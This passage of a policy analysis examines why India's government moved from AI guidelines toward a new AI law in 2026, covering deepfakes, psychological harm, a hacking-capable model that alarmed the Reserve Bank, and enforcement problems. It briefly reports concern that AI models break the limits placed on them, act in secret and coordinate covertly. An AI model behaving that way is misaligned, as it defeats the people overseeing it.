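The age of the IT Act can't explain why the government changed its mind, because the Act was already 25 years old when the committee decided that amendments would be enough. Deepfakes are only a slightly better explanation. Vaishnaw said they were improving so quickly that people found it hard to tell them from genuine content. But Krishnan had said in July that existing provisions had been adequate for the initial concerns about deepfakes, and the February rules were in force by October.

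Of these concerns, the guidelines covered psychological harm least. Vaishnaw said that AI had been associated with certain psychological disorders, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*, but he does not appear to have named the disorders or given figures for India. The committee had warned that recommendation engines exploit children's developing brains to hold their attention, but it did not discuss adults who become dependent on chatbots. No sectoral regulator clearly supervises general chatbots, so such harm could be a good reason for a law.

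The evidence of a new risk is strongest for hacking. In April 2026, five months after the guidelines came out, Anthropic restricted its new model Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability.

Indian regulators were already responding when Vaishnaw gave his June interview. Nadkarni reports that the Reserve Bank gave banks and other firms it supervises until 30 June to complete a board-approved assessment of the gaps in their defences against advanced AI. On 5 June, Reserve Bank deputy governor Swaminathan Janakiraman confirmed that the bank and a forum of several regulators were discussing Mythos-class models.

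The Reserve Bank did not need an AI law to do this, which supports the committee's faith in strong sectoral regulators. But it could only make banks improve their own defences. It has no power to make a developer abroad test a model before releasing it, even if the model is good at breaking into banks.

Figures on actual attacks are harder to interpret. IBM's 2026 report on data breaches classified 26% of malicious breaches in India as AI-generated, according to Nadkarni. That could include anything from a phishing email polished by a chatbot to an attack an agent carried out by itself. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security lost an average of 213 million rupees per breach, compared with 316 million for those that didn't. Better-run companies may be more likely to buy such tools, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. Still, the gap suggests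 that spending on defence could reduce the damage whether or not Parliament passes a law.

Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report whose title means roughly "A law to control AI?", presents the October announcement alongside worldwide concern that AI models break the limits placed on them and act in secret. This concern is close to the committee's earlier warning about loss of control, but the newspaper made the connection, and Vaishnaw does not seem to have given the concern as a reason.

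The US order that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models came on 12 June, two days after the press reported Vaishnaw's call for a new law, so it cannot have started the government's shift towards a law either. Krishnan referred to the order in July, which suggests that it may have made regulation easier to defend.

### What is known of the planned law

Vaishnaw said on 8 October that the consultation paper would become the basis for regulation. It would cover safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and other harm to users, worker training, and ways to ensure no section of society is left behind. In July, Krishnan wanted "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow". Prokerala reports that policymakers want to address the most advanced models while leaving startups some flexibility, and that India does not intend to copy the EU's AI Act or the lighter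 approach the US first took.

Neither official has said whom the law would bind, who would enforce it or how large the penalties would be. Its form is also uncertain. Nadkarni suggested in July that AI provisions might become part of the long-planned replacement for the IT Act. India could then get binding rules for AI developers without a separate AI law, which would technically be consistent with the committee's original conclusion.

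Much of the guidelines' approach would carry over into a law. Patel's *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw argued in January 2026 that law alone could not govern the digital age and that India would combine legislation with its own technical tools. He repeated the point in October, and Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) describes the consultation paper as the foundation of a "techno-legal regulatory framework". The approach would still have limits, because software can label a video, but Parliament or a regulator would have to define psychological harm before any software could prevent it.

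Human oversight would also remain. The committee wanted people to have final control "as far as possible", and the February explainer used the phrase "wherever possible". On 23 October Vaishnaw said that oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. This sounds stricter, but it comes from a speech rather than a draft law. He also urged the three or four leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

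Industry's role is the least clear part. "The industry has to take the primary responsibility," he said on 8 October. If a chatbot encouraged a depressed user to stop taking medication, a law could make the developer pay compensation, or it could require only that developers follow a code written by their own industry body. Either could count as primary responsibility, but only the first would give the user grounds to sue. Aryan reports a significant role for industry in putting the rules into practice, which would also fit the second.

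Vaishnaw did not mention several topics that worry many critics, including hiring software, facial recognition and a state's use of AI to decide who gets food, although his point about leaving no section of society behind might cover some of this. A law on deepfakes and dangerous models could therefore pass without helping a family that loses its ration card because of a faulty match.

### A planned revision or a failed premise?

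The text of the guidelines supports the view that they worked as designed. The committee limited its finding to "this stage", asked for regular reviews, and included new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" in the long-term part of its action plan. If Parliament had passed a detailed AI law in 2025, the government might now be amending it to deal with models that didn't exist when it was drafted, whereas under the guidelines it only had to change its policy.

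The process fits that view less well. The committee wanted the government to gather evidence first, through an incident database, a classification of risks for India and a review of legal gaps, then amend existing laws, and then pass new ones. The government seems to have moved to the last step without publishing the results of the earlier ones. Because the committee set no threshold for a law, nobody outside the government can check Vaishnaw's claim that the risks have crossed one. One threshold might have been that a model on sale in India could break into a replica of a power company's network without human help.

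The alternative reading, that the premise failed within a year, is right about some risks and wrong about others. The committee's claim that existing laws could address many harms has held up fairly well where a regulator is active or a court is willing to apply an old statute. On 24 July, for example, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI's request for interim relief against OpenAI. Nadkarni reports that the court found, at that preliminary stage, that storing ANI's work to train models fell within the fair-dealing exception. The case continues, but the court did not need a new statute to make this initial finding.

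The premise is now weakest for advanced models. The committee had decided not to regulate the technology itself, but within months a new model worried banking regulators because of its general abilities, regardless of its intended use. The committee could not have known about that model. But it had already listed cyberattacks and covert coordination among the risks, so it could have considered what India would do if a developer released a dangerous system, instead of leaving that to later foresight exercises.

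The government's new argument casts doubt on the earlier assessment of the IT Act, because if the Act is too old for AI in 2026, it was too old in 2025. The committee partly agreed, since it wanted amendments to settle how the law treats AI companies. Those amendments had still not appeared when Vaishnaw began to call for a new law. If the government had made them promptly, it might have had less need for one.

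### Will a law follow?

Industry appears to have said little in public about the October plan, although Vaishnaw said in June that the government was already discussing a law with companies. Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive at the IT company Persistent Systems, cautiously welcomed the plan in August. Nadkarni thinks a central law could bring some structure and clarity to a growing mix of principles, sector rules and court decisions, provided it does not slow innovation. A startup with no compliance staff might see it differently.

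Officials may have delayed the paper to rewrite it for the latest models, which would show that they take it seriously, or they may be less committed than the minister's speeches suggest. Either way, advanced models are a weak reason for a long delay, because they will keep changing and a consultation paper only has to ask questions. The committee's own argument for broad principles applies here too, since a question such as "Who should test a powerful model before release?" does not depend on which models are newest.

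A law would also be hard to enforce against companies abroad. At the July event, Krishnan admitted that many providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and traffic, serve Indians from other countries without registering in India. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reports that he also said the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps that people had misused to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. The government can limit an app's spread through app stores, but it has no similar way to recall an open-weight AI model that people have already downloaded.

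India's data protection law shows how long the process can take. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023. The government issued the rules 27 months later, and the Act takes full effect in May 2027, 45 months after it passed. On the same timetable, companies would not have to comply fully with an AI law passed in July 2027 until April 2031. The government can move much faster by amending the IT Rules, as it did for deepfakes, but those rules bind intermediaries, and many developers of advanced models may not be intermediaries.
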